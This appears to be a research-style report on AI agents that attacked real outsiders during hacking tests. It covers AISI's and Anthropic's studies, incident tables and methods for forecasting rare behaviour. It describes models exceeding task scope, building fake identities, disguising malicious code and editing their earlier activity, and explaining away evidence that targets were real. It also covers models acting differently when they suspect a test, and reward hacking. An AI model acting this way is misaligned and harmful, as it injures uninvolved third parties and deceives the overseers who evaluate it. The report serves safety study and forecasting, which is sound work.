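Other models behaved similarly. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked even when they said that attacking would cause harm: Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. Mythos 5 needed several edits before it usually said that attacking would cause harm, whereas the others said so consistently. The researchers left out GPT-6 Astra because it suspected a simulation so often that they could not interpret its results.

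The size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap. The other models were continuing an attack that Mythos 5 had begun, with an account already open and the malicious code already prepared. This tested whether a model would abandon somebody else's bad plan, which may be easier to fail than a test of whether it would form the plan itself. Models that gave up the attack typically did not undo the earlier actions against the maintainer.

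The researchers suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not test this without access to the training data. Whatever the cause, a forecaster should give little weight to a model's answer about whether it would attack someone. PropensityBench supports this, since the models it tested nearly always said a tool was forbidden but often used it anyway.

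Many models also attacked without mentioning possible harm. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained written reasoning about it.

### Bad arguments in one direction

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often said no and gave poor reasons. They listed 15 types of argument that they considered clearly invalid, and counted how often each appeared in the models' answers. These were among the ones Mythos 5 used:

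| Argument that the maintainer was simulated | Share of Mythos 5's answers | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The project contains instructions for an AI coding assistant | 90% | Many human programmers use such assistants |
| The maintainer's profile invites contributions | 49% | So do many real profiles |
| The exercise must have a reliable solution | 34% | Assumes that the attack is the solution |
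| The project matches the theme of the exercise | 21% | Mythos 5 had searched for projects that matched |
| A real exercise would never permit an attack on a stranger | 17% | Assumes that the exercise permits this attack |
| The date is 2026, so the surroundings must be artificial | 12% | It was 2026 |

Mythos 5 reasoned that attacking an uninvolved person would be unethical, and concluded that the person must therefore be involved. This argument is especially troubling because the model treated an ethical objection to the attack as a reason to continue.

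Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They see this as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches a conclusion because it allows the task to continue. Anthropic had described similar biased reasoning in September. All the models gave some invalid arguments, but Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The one-sidedness may be partly because the maintainer was in fact real, which would make invalid arguments for that conclusion harder to notice.

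A further experiment avoids that problem. In the 25 runs with all 16 edits, the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. The longer it had been attacking, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help with its task. But Opus 5, which assessed what Mythos 5 had learned along the way, found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, no evidence either way in six, and evidence for a link in one. Mythos 5's answers became less consistent with the evidence, as they had when Anthropic questioned it about the malicious Python package.

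### One hundred simulated challenges

The edited summaries all came from one incident. To find out how common the behaviour is, Järviniemi and colleagues used software to generate 100 scenarios, each a hacking challenge with a stated target. Every run began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. In one published example, the agent had been trying for more than 19 hours. The researchers then measured how far each model went towards attacking somebody unrelated to the challenge.

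They distinguished five stages. A model might investigate an outsider, develop and test an attack, create a fake identity, try to influence a human reviewer, and finally try to deliver malicious code. Only the last three would affect anyone outside the exercise. All eight models often investigated outsiders, but they differed greatly in how often they reached the final stage:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not attacking |
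|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
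| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but apparently for different reasons (last column). Opus 5.5 mostly objected to attacking, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that it could not see how to, for example because something blocked access to an account it needed. GPT-5.5 often did attack in the edited-summary experiment, where it started with a working account, so its 0% here probably reflects limited skill more than restraint.

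The same may be true of Opus 4.8. Its 8% is also likely to be too low because it reasoned at such length that 153 of its 200 runs reached the limit on how much text the model can handle. By then it had created a fake identity in 27% of runs.

Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. AISI tested Astra before its public release and published the result in September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues think growing capability may partly explain the rise, since a model that can overcome more obstacles has fewer practical reasons to stop. They warn that attacks could become more frequent with each generation unless alignment improves too.

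In these scenarios, attacking models wrote about possible harm to real people more often, in 40% of Mythos 5's attacking runs and 99% of Astra's. They then found reasons to continue. Some accepted harm to bystanders as a side effect, and some claimed that the rules allowed or expected the attack. Others inferred authorisation from a routine message telling them to carry on, much as one of OpenAI's agents had done with another agent's "GO".

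The runs all began after long failure at a hacking task, with the cyber classifiers off, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary work. The rates also depend heavily on how the test is designed. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never delivered an attack in these runs, but they did something severely harmful in about a third of runs of Anthropic's simulated exercise, which counted more kinds of behaviour.

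### What the models suspected

The study's main weakness is that it ran entirely in simulation. A model that notices this may behave differently than it would on the real internet, which can distort the results in two ways.

If a model suspects that its surroundings are artificial, it could attack more freely because it thinks nobody will get hurt, and the test would then overstate the danger. Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tools were returning made-up results, which was true. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and every other model in less than 10%. Most models, including Mythos 5, wrote more often that services such as GitHub were real than that they were simulated. Astra's 32% is therefore much harder to interpret than Mythos 5's 60%, although Astra's attacks still broke the rules it had been given.

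A model may instead suspect that the test is checking how it behaves rather than how well it hacks. It could then behave better than usual, and the test would understate the danger. Mythos 5 voiced this suspicion in only 2% of runs, though when the researchers asked it afterwards what the test was for, it answered correctly 45% of the time. The newer Claude models, which rarely or never attacked, suspected an alignment test much more often.

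Even when a model correctly suspects that it is in a simulation, that does not fully excuse an attack. Mythos 5 had also claimed to be in a simulation while attacking a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that its models showed signs of suspecting a simulation in 0.76% of traffic from real work inside the company. A model that attacks whenever it decides the world is fake could therefore also attack outside a test. The researchers advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation.

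The study has other limits. Its evidence about motives comes from what the models wrote, which may not show how they reached their decisions. Opus 5, one of the models tested, also simulated the outside world and classified the results. The researchers suspect that training rewards models for reaching whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, but they call their evidence indirect.

### Where Anthropic and AISI differ

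Anthropic published its own assessment of the incident on 23 October, the same day as AISI's study. Järviniemi and colleagues worked closely with Anthropic and discussed findings with it along the way, so the two groups' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be. Each group also had a stake in the conclusions, since AISI had set up the test and Anthropic had built the model. METR is to review the incident independently, with access to the transcripts.

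According to XenoSpectrum, the two organisations used different methods but both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and newer models attacked far less. Anthropic rated the attack about as serious as Mythos 5's earlier upload of a malicious Python package, but thought the model had strayed somewhat less from its task this time because it tried permitted methods first.

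Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may partly explain why the newer Claude models did better. AISI replies that it cannot rule out that these models recognised an alignment test and behaved accordingly. If they did, their better results may not mean that they are safer outside tests.

Suspicion of a test, AISI's explanation, could account for the whole improvement only if models were suspicious in almost every run. Suppose a model attacks in 60% of the runs in which it suspects nothing and in none of the others. If it is suspicious in 2% of runs, it attacks in 59% overall. If it is suspicious in half of them, it still attacks in 30%. To reach the 1% that AISI measured for Opus 5, it would have to be suspicious in about 98% of runs, so training probably contributed to the improvement. But models may suspect a test without writing it down, so nobody can rule out suspicion in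 98% of runs from their written reasoning alone.

The newer models mostly wrote that they stopped because an attack would be harmful or out of scope. This also slightly supports Anthropic's view, although a model trying to pass an alignment test would write much the same. AISI is trying to make its simulations more realistic, which should give models less reason to suspect a test and so help separate the two explanations.

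## What the cases share and where they differ

AISI's more realistic simulations may eventually settle its disagreement with Anthropic about the newer models. Ten cases from 2025 and 2026 are already documented well enough to compare.

| Case | Degree of direction | Offensive task | How the agent came to the target | Cyber safeguards | Solvable as set | Sign that the target was real | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
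| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Named target | Yes | Operators entered it | On, but operators lied to the model | For a handful of targets | Operators described a real security test | A handful of break-ins |
| hackerbot-claw | Probably delegated | Yes | Scan for one kind of weakness | Unknown | For some targets | Well-known public projects | Ran code in at least three projects |
| Irregular's office wiki | Out of scope | No | It held the answer | Unclear | Not with the analyst's login | Employer's own wiki (simulated) | Read a restricted report |
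| OpenAI agent seeking a protein file | Out of scope | No | Guess about the file's source | Unclear | Not with its access | Real public site | Tried a stranger's token; result unknown |
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Out of scope | Yes | Restricted dataset, then exposed logins | Off | Often impossible | Agents knew it was outside the task | Ran commands on 41 servers, took private code |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Out of scope | Yes | Came across the machine | Off | Not after it cut off its own target | Model almost never considered it | Read one person's data |
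| Claude Opus 4.7 | Out of scope | Yes | Nearly the same name as the fictional target | Off | Unclear; no progress in four runs | Model recognised a real company | Copied user data, deleted an account |
| Claude Mythos 5 and PyPI | Out of scope | Yes | Exercise document named an unregistered package | Off | Perhaps only by this route | Strong, but explained away | Entered one company's database |
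| Internal Claude model | Out of scope | Yes | Machines near its vanished target | Off | Not after the target shut down | Mixed, mostly pointing to real | Entered one company's system, then stopped |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | Out of scope | Yes | GitHub search for the exercise's theme | Off | Faulty instructions in some runs | Strong, but explained away | Maintainer refused the code |

Meta disclosed another case in August 2026, in *Addressing an issue involving a third-party cyber evaluation of Muse Spark 1.1*. Meta's model was also in a misconfigured hacking test. Järviniemi and colleagues cite the case as evidence that attacks on real targets are not limited to one developer. They also cite a September NBC News report, in which Google said its model had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems, and OpenAI's notices about two more incidents that month. With four developers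 affected, a quirk in one company's training is an unlikely explanation.

In nine of the ten cases in the table, the agent was serving a task somebody had given it. The tenth agent, hackerbot-claw, probably was too, though its instructions are unknown. No case is clearly self-initiated. The closest is the group of OpenAI agents that gave up on their own exercises and helped others attack.

Most of the tasks were offensive, but some were not. The office analyst was looking for an answer for a colleague, and the agent with the stranger's token was trying to get a protein file. Anthropic's sandbox scenarios covered ordinary software engineering, data work and running servers. Anthropic concluded that pushing past boundaries is not unique to hacking tasks.

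Hacking tests may also dominate the table because people looked there. Testers switch off the filters in these tests and keep the transcripts. But Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts included many tests unrelated to hacking and found nothing else as severe, so where people looked probably doesn't fully explain the pattern.

Nearly every out-of-scope attack began after the agent got stuck, partly because an agent that solves its exercise stops working. Most agents that get stuck don't attack strangers, but they often cheat in smaller ways. A week before it discovered its own incident, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

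The agents targeted whatever resembled their task or was close to it, such as a company with a similar name or a project with a matching theme. This looks quite unlike how a criminal gang chooses victims, which is by weighing the likely ransom against the cost of the attempt. An organisation's wealth and defences would have been poor predictors of whether the agents targeted it.

The cases differ most in how the agents behaved once they started. In the four incidents Anthropic investigated, the models worked alone and never tried to hide what they had done. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 disguised its malicious code and edited its earlier activity. The same model had behaved openly in one hacking test and deceptively in another, so openness in one incident is only weak evidence of openness in the next.

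### Faulty tests or faulty models

Anthropic at first blamed the test set-up for its incidents, and there is a good case for that view. Isolated machines would have kept the attacks away from real victims. A working exit command would probably have ended two of the runs early. Anthropic also thinks that uploading the malicious Python package may have been the intended solution, in which case Mythos 5 did what the exercise called for on a network that should have been closed.

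The missing safeguards also matter. When Anthropic ran its cyber classifiers on the three main transcripts, the classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, before the models had done much. These early triggers came mostly from the instructions, which described a hacking exercise. An agent told to sort invoices would not cause them. But when the classifiers saw only the models' actions, they still flagged more than 40% of the turns, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session.

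Claude Code has another filter, for users who let the agent act without asking them to approve each step. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. Anthropic suspects that the internal model's work looked too much like a normal CTF task, which the filter is instructed to allow.

The argument that the models were at fault relies on tests that kept the situation the same and changed only the model. Anthropic replayed the moments just before the harmful actions and let different models take the next turn. The table gives the approximate share of replays in which each model did not take the harmful action.

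| Transcript replayed | Model from the incident | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and PyPI | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Internal model | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | About half | 82% |

The test environment cannot explain these differences, because the models in each row all faced the same one. Anthropic warns that the replays are a poor guide to how often the newer models would attack on their own, since each took a single turn after a long history that another model had written. The comparison between models is still fairly sound despite this limitation. The situation also matters a lot, since Opus 5 always declined in one transcript and almost never declined in another.

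AISI (2026) says test environments must prevent harm however the models behave, and it treats the models' failure to respect limits as a separate contributing cause. It seems right to include both, because the models' dispositions led them to attempt the attacks and the open connection let those attacks reach real people.

The models' dispositions matter more for a forecast because laboratories can close their test networks, but many customers' agents need the internet. If one of those agents gets stuck, only filters and the model's restraint can keep it from attacking a stranger's server.

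### Whether belief in a simulation is an excuse

Attacking a practice target is not wrong, so an agent that sincerely mistook a real target for a practice one would be partly excused. The internal Claude model has the strongest case for this excuse. After its target vanished, it used roughly 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it could reach was real. It had some reason to suspect a fake, because a well-known public storage folder was missing and some replies arrived implausibly fast.

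The model's belief about whether the internet was real also affected what it did. Anthropic restarted the model at the point where it had recognised a real company, and wrote the opening of its reasoning. The model backed off in every rerun when the opening called the situation real, in 14% when the opening was neutral, and in none when it called the internet simulated. In another experiment, researchers showed the model only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. It always started looking for simulated targets, but never went on to attack real ones.

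Training may have made such mistakes likely. Many of the websites and programs used in training are mock-ups, so Anthropic thinks its models may tend to treat an environment as simulated whenever it is unclear whether it is real. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and called it acceptable because, as it correctly stated, the environment was simulated. In one of these episodes, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card.

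The opposing view is that the belief came after the decision. Even the internal model read the evidence unevenly. During the run it took only 31% of the evidence to point towards the real internet, while a fresh copy judged that 66% did. When researchers asked whether it would continue if it knew its target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers. It carried on anyway in 210 of those 225 cases, usually by arguing that the target was simulated.

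Mythos 5's behavior is much harder to excuse, because evidence that its surroundings were real changed its statements far more than its actions. Researchers sometimes got it to acknowledge a small chance of real harm, then asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it retracted the acknowledgment and stated that its surroundings were certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered the estimate to "1 to 2% or less" when challenged.

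Mythos 5's training records suggest that the claim of being in a simulation was one convenient argument among many. Anthropic sorted the training episodes in which the model recognised a rule and then argued its way around it. The most common argument, used in 42.1% of these episodes, was that the tests would not check. "This isn't real" accounted for 0.5%. A model that habitually finds reasons to continue would presumably find another if it could not use this one.

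The dispute is hard to settle for any single run. In August, AISI was unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). But the attacks by Opus 4.7 and the early Opus 4.6 did not depend on a simulation, since neither model claimed to be in one.

An agent that sincerely believes its targets are probably simulated can still harm real ones. Suppose it accurately estimates a 5% chance that each target is real and attacks anyway. A thousand such attacks would hit about 50 real victims. A careful agent would check first or leave the target alone, but Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

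The distinction still helps with prediction. If a mistaken belief causes the attacks, clearer signs that a system is real should prevent many of them. If the belief is an excuse, such signs will do little, and only firm limits or filters will help. The internal model seems to fit mostly the first case, and Mythos 5 the second.

### Why newer Claude models attack less

The strongest evidence for better training comes from Anthropic's tracking of one model through its development. On the company's scale for biased reasoning, where 10 is worst, Opus 5 averaged about 4.4 early in its reinforcement learning and 1.7 near the end. Older Claude models mostly averaged between 4.5 and 5.9.

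The newer models were also more likely to accept that a victim was real. When Anthropic questioned models at the critical moments in earlier transcripts, Mythos 5.1 acknowledged that the systems were real in about 65% of answers for the Mythos 5 transcripts and 79% for the internal model transcripts. Mythos 5 did so in fewer than a quarter of its answers. In Anthropic's simulated CTF task, the newer models concluded less often that everything was fake, and they were less likely to do severe harm even when they did. If they behaved well only because they had noticed the simulation, one would expect them to mention it more often than the older models did.

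However, a model can suspect that someone is checking its behaviour without writing that the systems are fake, and AISI's evidence concerns that suspicion. Järviniemi and colleagues read transcripts by hand and thought this suspicion might partly explain why Opus 5.5 never attacked. They found that models generally hold back when they suspect that their alignment is being tested.

This suspicion has also appeared before. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. The rate was much higher in the scenarios most relevant here, including those that gave the model a lot of autonomy.

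A less discussed possibility lies between these two. Anthropic now trains its models on impossible tasks that reward them for accepting failure, and its simulated CTF task is also impossible as set. Without suspecting anything, a model could learn to give up in exercises of this type, which would be a real improvement, but still attack someone when it meets a different kind of obstacle.

OpenAI has had to address the same concern. It revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training the model. It also added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

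OpenAI's models don't show steady improvement. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, but AISI found Astra several times more likely than Sol to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Both results can be true because the tests put the models in different situations. Still, anyone who had seen only OpenAI's result would have expected Astra to do better in AISI's test.

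Training probably explains a good part of the fall in Anthropic's rates, since Opus 5 changed so much during a single training run. Nobody yet knows how large a part, so for now the low rates of the newest Claude models are best treated as the optimistic end of a range.

### Whether propensity rises with capability

A more capable model can carry out more of the attacks it is willing to attempt. AISI suspects this partly explains why OpenAI's newer models attacked more often.

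A rough calculation suggests that skill is only part of the explanation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 59% success rate for Astra on a set of ten long hacking scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose these figures stand for the share of cases in which each model is able to mount an attack, so that:

attack rate = willingness × ability

AISI's attack rates were 32% for Astra and 7% for Sol. Dividing each rate by the model's ability gives a willingness of about 54% for Astra and 26% for Sol. On these assumptions, Astra's ability and willingness were each roughly double Sol's. This split is only an illustration, because the tests measured different things and Astra may have been more willing because it thought its surroundings were fake. But since greater ability also raises the attack rate, a rising rate alone can't establish that models are becoming more willing.

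More capable models don't necessarily attack more. Anthropic's Mythos 5 delivered malicious code in 60% of AISI's simulated challenges, while Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. A loss of skill doesn't explain the drop, since Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the most capable model in its comparison. Even if much of the drop came from Mythos 5.1 recognising that it was being tested, Mythos 5 looks like an outlier, because it was also the most willing to attack outsiders in most of the other comparisons.

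Willingness also varies by type of misbehaviour. In an earlier test, AISI gave models the beginning of an attempt to sabotage research and checked whether they would continue it. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did. Yet Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs, so its good result on the sabotage test evidently did not carry over to when it was stuck on a hacking task.

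More worryingly, the training that makes models more capable may also make them more willing to attack unprompted. Anthropic found in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* that reward hacking and reward-seeking (working for whatever earns a high score) can start in flawed training tasks and lead to serious misbehaviour elsewhere.

A model that works to satisfy its grader has an incentive to learn how it is graded, which could lead it to attack unprompted. Most of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face to learn about a scorer. But Anthropic had deliberately encouraged reward hacking in the one Claude version that attacked the company's simulated Hugging Face, so that result shows only that flawed training can produce such an attack.

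Other training runs show that the effect is not inevitable. It seems to depend more on what a run rewards than on how long the run lasts. Anthropic found mild biased reasoning in about 2–4% of training episodes for five recent models, and the rate stayed flat or fell during training. In the computer-use tasks where Mythos 5 most often excused reckless acts by calling them simulated, the share of episodes with this reasoning fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training.

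Capability sets a rough upper limit on how often attacks succeed, and training determines how close a model comes to that limit. The time horizon has grown fairly smoothly for years, so forecasters can extrapolate it. Propensity has no comparable trend. Two models from the same company, a few months apart, can differ by a factor of 200 on the same test.

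## Existing forecasts and how to estimate the rate of unprompted attacks

Few people have tried to forecast AI agents' propensity to attack unprompted, which is erratic. Most published forecasts are about how much AI will help people who already want to attack somebody.

### What forecasters have predicted

The UK's NCSC expects AI to make break-ins more effective and more frequent through 2027, according to Koch. It also expects attackers to exploit newly published flaws sooner, and thinks only highly capable groups will benefit fully from the best models in the near term. These forecasts cover attacks that people direct, mostly against named targets.

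Koch's own forecast, from May 2026, covers three years. Koch expects more convincing scam messages and faster use of published flaws in the first six months, and partly autonomous reconnaissance within 18 months. Between 18 and 36 months, Koch expects criminals to sell packages that let more customers run multi-step attacks, and capable groups to use AI to find flaws and write exploits. Some of this could involve letting AI choose targets, because Koch expects automated campaigns to hit small firms that nobody would have picked individually. Koch also lists companies' own agents as a danger, but none of the dated predictions covers an agent that attacks on its own.

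Just Security summarised a prediction that highly autonomous cyber-capable agents could be feasible before the end of the decade. The prediction gives a rough date for when somebody could launch such an agent, but it doesn't cover whether an agent would attack without being told to.

The only forecasts of out-of-scope attacks are general statements without probabilities or dates. AISI wrote in August 2026 that behaviour like that of its agents could become more common as models become more capable and accessible, but that it could not yet say how likely it was in other contexts. A month later, Anthropic called such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. None of these forecasts covers self-initiated attacks.

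### How earlier forecasts fared

Most forecasts of AI capability have underestimated progress. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting contests) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did so by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

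Hacking forecasts have also underestimated the pace of progress. AISI shortened its estimate of the doubling time within three months, and the next models improved faster than even the new estimate predicted. The last period in Koch's forecast begins in November 2027, yet a state-backed group was already using Claude to find flaws and write exploits in September 2025. The forecast could still be right if Koch meant the date when such use becomes widespread, but the wording is unclear on this, which makes the forecast hard to score.

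Judgements about propensity have failed because testers hadn't thought of the situation in which the model would misbehave, rather than because they had extrapolated a trend badly. AISI gave its agents open internet access because it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. Anthropic had no warning of its incidents from its pre-release tests, and later explained that it had never tested a hacking exercise with mixed signs of realism and no solution within scope.

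Propensity forecasts can also be too high. Extrapolating from Mythos 5, one would have expected Mythos 5.1 to attack at least as often in AISI's simulations, but it hardly ever did. Todd's results are a good reason to move capability forecasts earlier, but not propensity forecasts.

### Adding up the situations

An estimate has to add up many different situations, because an agent that almost never attacks during office work may attack often during a hacking test:

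expected successful attacks = sum over situations of (runs × chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds)

A situation here means a combination of model, kind of task and environment, including whether the agent has internet access and whether the filters are on. Because this definition already includes opportunity, opportunity doesn't need its own factor.

The numbers in this example are invented, though the 20% is close to a measured rate:

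| Situation | Runs a year | Chance of an attempt | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking test, open internet, no filters | 1,000 | 20% | 5% | 10 |
| Routine task blocked by an outsider's system | 10 million | 1 in 50,000 | 5% | 10 |
| All other routine tasks | 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 5% | 0.05 |

The blocked routine tasks produce as many break-ins as the hacking tests, although each run is 10,000 times less likely to lead to an attempt. They also contribute most of the uncertainty, because researchers can only guess at their rate, whereas the rate for hacking tests has been measured on live systems. If the true rate for hacking tests were 35%, the total would rise from about 20 break-ins to 28. If the rate for blocked routine tasks were ten times higher, the total would rise to 110.

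### What AISI's counts support

AISI's July test is the best source for the first row, because all 122 runs had open internet access and staff reviewed each one. The last column below shows the true rates reasonably compatible with each count, assuming the runs were independent.

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11–35% |
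| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models together | 0 of 44 | 0% | Up to 7% |

The 7% upper limit is the attack rate at which 44 runs would still have a 5% chance of producing no attacks. If each run leads to an attack with probability p, the chance of no attacks in 44 runs is (1 − p)⁴⁴, which equals 5% when p is about 6.6%. For zero attacks in N runs, the upper limit is about 3/N.

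That limit applies to the five models as a group. If each had about nine runs, the limit for any one of them would be about 28%, above Mythos 5's measured rate. The zero is therefore weak evidence about any single model. A clean record is also evidence only about the behaviour tested. In an earlier study, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously sabotaged safety research, but AISI warned that this result could not rule out such sabotage, partly because the models may have recognised the test.

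All the serious attempts in AISI's test failed. Ten runs with attempts and no success are compatible with a success rate of up to about 26%. A thousand new Mythos 5 runs under the same conditions should produce about 210 runs with an attempt and between zero and about 50 break-ins.

### Why Anthropic's rate is so much lower

Anthropic's first scan found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Mythos 5's rate in AISI's test was roughly 5,000 times higher, but the two organisations were counting different things.

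AISI counted any action against outsiders, whether or not it worked. The one GPT-5.6 Sol run was counted because of two actions that, according to OpenAI, the model took while trying to find a path into the simulated network. iTnews reports that they involved using public relay services to connect the model's attack tools. Anthropic counted only runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. By that standard AISI's count would probably be zero out of 122, which is compatible with any rate up to about 2.4%, including one in 23,500, so the two results don't contradict each other.

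The denominators differ too. All of AISI's agents had internet access, whereas Anthropic's total covers runs in which Claude could have obtained it, and the company has not said in how many it did. If Claude obtained access in one run in a hundred, the rate among those runs would be about 0.4%. Anthropic's total may also include runs from as far back as February 2025, when the company began such tests, and presumably covers many exercises that models solved quickly. AISI ran recent models on long tasks, some with faulty instructions.

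A few moderate differences can produce a factor of 5,000. Suppose one in a hundred of Anthropic's runs had open internet access, one in ten of those got badly stuck, and one in five attempts succeeded. Starting from Mythos 5's 21%, the rate would be 21% × 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/5, or about one in 24,000. These fractions are invented, so the match is not evidence about the real ones, but the same underlying behaviour can produce two such different rates.

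Anthropic's figure could instead be too low, because its scan may have missed break-ins. The scan relied on an AI agent and missed a fourth incident, whereas AISI combined automated scans with expert reading of its 122 runs. If Anthropic's scan caught only half of the break-ins, the true rate would be twice Anthropic's figure.

Anthropic's later, wider search, which flagged about 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, is better evidence about routine work. If most of those transcripts were routine tasks and the search missed nothing, finding no severe attacks among them limits the rate to at most about one in three million. At that rate, a billion customer runs would still produce over 300 severe attacks. Milder break-ins, like the one in which Claude ran commands on a stranger's server, could be more common, and some would count towards the 2027 question on ordinary use.

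### Runs that influence one another

All of these ranges assume that runs are independent, but many runs share a cause. In four of Anthropic's six runs, the agent attacked the same company because the company's name nearly matched the fictional target's. Counting incidents instead of runs gives three in 141,006, or about one in 47,000. In AISI's test, all the runs used one of two simulated networks, and an error in the instructions affected several of them.

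Survey statisticians correct for shared causes by reducing the number of observations:

effective runs = runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs in each group with a shared set-up, and ρ is how similar outcomes within a group are, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (identical). If Mythos 5's 43 runs split evenly between the two networks and ρ is only 0.1, they give about as much information as 14 independent runs. The range for its attack rate then widens from 11–35% to about 7–47%. Two groups are too few to estimate ρ well, so the wider range is also approximate.

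Agents can also affect each other directly, as when a Mythos 5 agent in AISI's test leaked its own GitHub login for others to use. Correcting the sample size doesn't account for this, because one agent's action changes what the next one can do.

The chance that any attack happens in a given year depends on whether agents attack separately or in groups. An average of ten attacking agents a year could mean ten unrelated attacks every year, or one attack every 70 years by a group of 700, like the one that attacked Hugging Face. At least one attack in 2027 is nearly certain in the first case but has only about a 1.4% chance in the second.

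### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A test of a thousand runs will usually miss behaviour that occurs once in a million runs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for estimating the probability of such behaviour before anyone has seen it.

A single answer shows only whether the model misbehaved that time, but the probability of misbehaviour can be measured even when it is small. For each test prompt, forecasters can estimate the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, called the elicitation probability, either from the probabilities the model assigns to its words or by running the prompt many times. In a large deployment, most of the danger often comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities.

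Next they look at how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts. Let Q(n) be the level that one prompt in n exceeds, which is roughly the probability for the riskiest of n prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for many distributions:

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

Jones and colleagues estimate C and k from the ten riskiest prompts in the test, then use the formula for a much larger n.

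Suppose the riskiest prompt in a hundred has a 0.01% probability of producing misbehaviour, and the riskiest in a thousand has a 1% probability. If Q is the riskiest prompt's probability, −ln Q halves from 9.2 to 4.6 as the number of prompts grows tenfold. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts should have a probability of 10%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 32%. A tester who tried each of the thousand prompts once would have seen no misbehaviour about 98% of the time.

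Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous instructions about 19 chemical and biological substances, using up to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of as many as 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 72% of cases. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

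They also tried the method on something closer to unprompted attacks. They wrote 100,000 standing instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, and asked it two-option questions about whether it would seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. When no instruction in the small test had made the model favour the bad option, their forecast of the highest probability of that option in the large set was off by 14 percentage points on average, a modest improvement on the simpler method's 18. When they forecast how many instructions would make the model favour the bad option, the average error was about a factor of 11, against more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

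### Where the method breaks down for agents

The questions are the weakest part of this method. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does in open-ended work, and AISI later found models attacking people after saying that this would cause harm. A forecast based on such answers could precisely estimate which options models choose without accurately predicting how often they attack.

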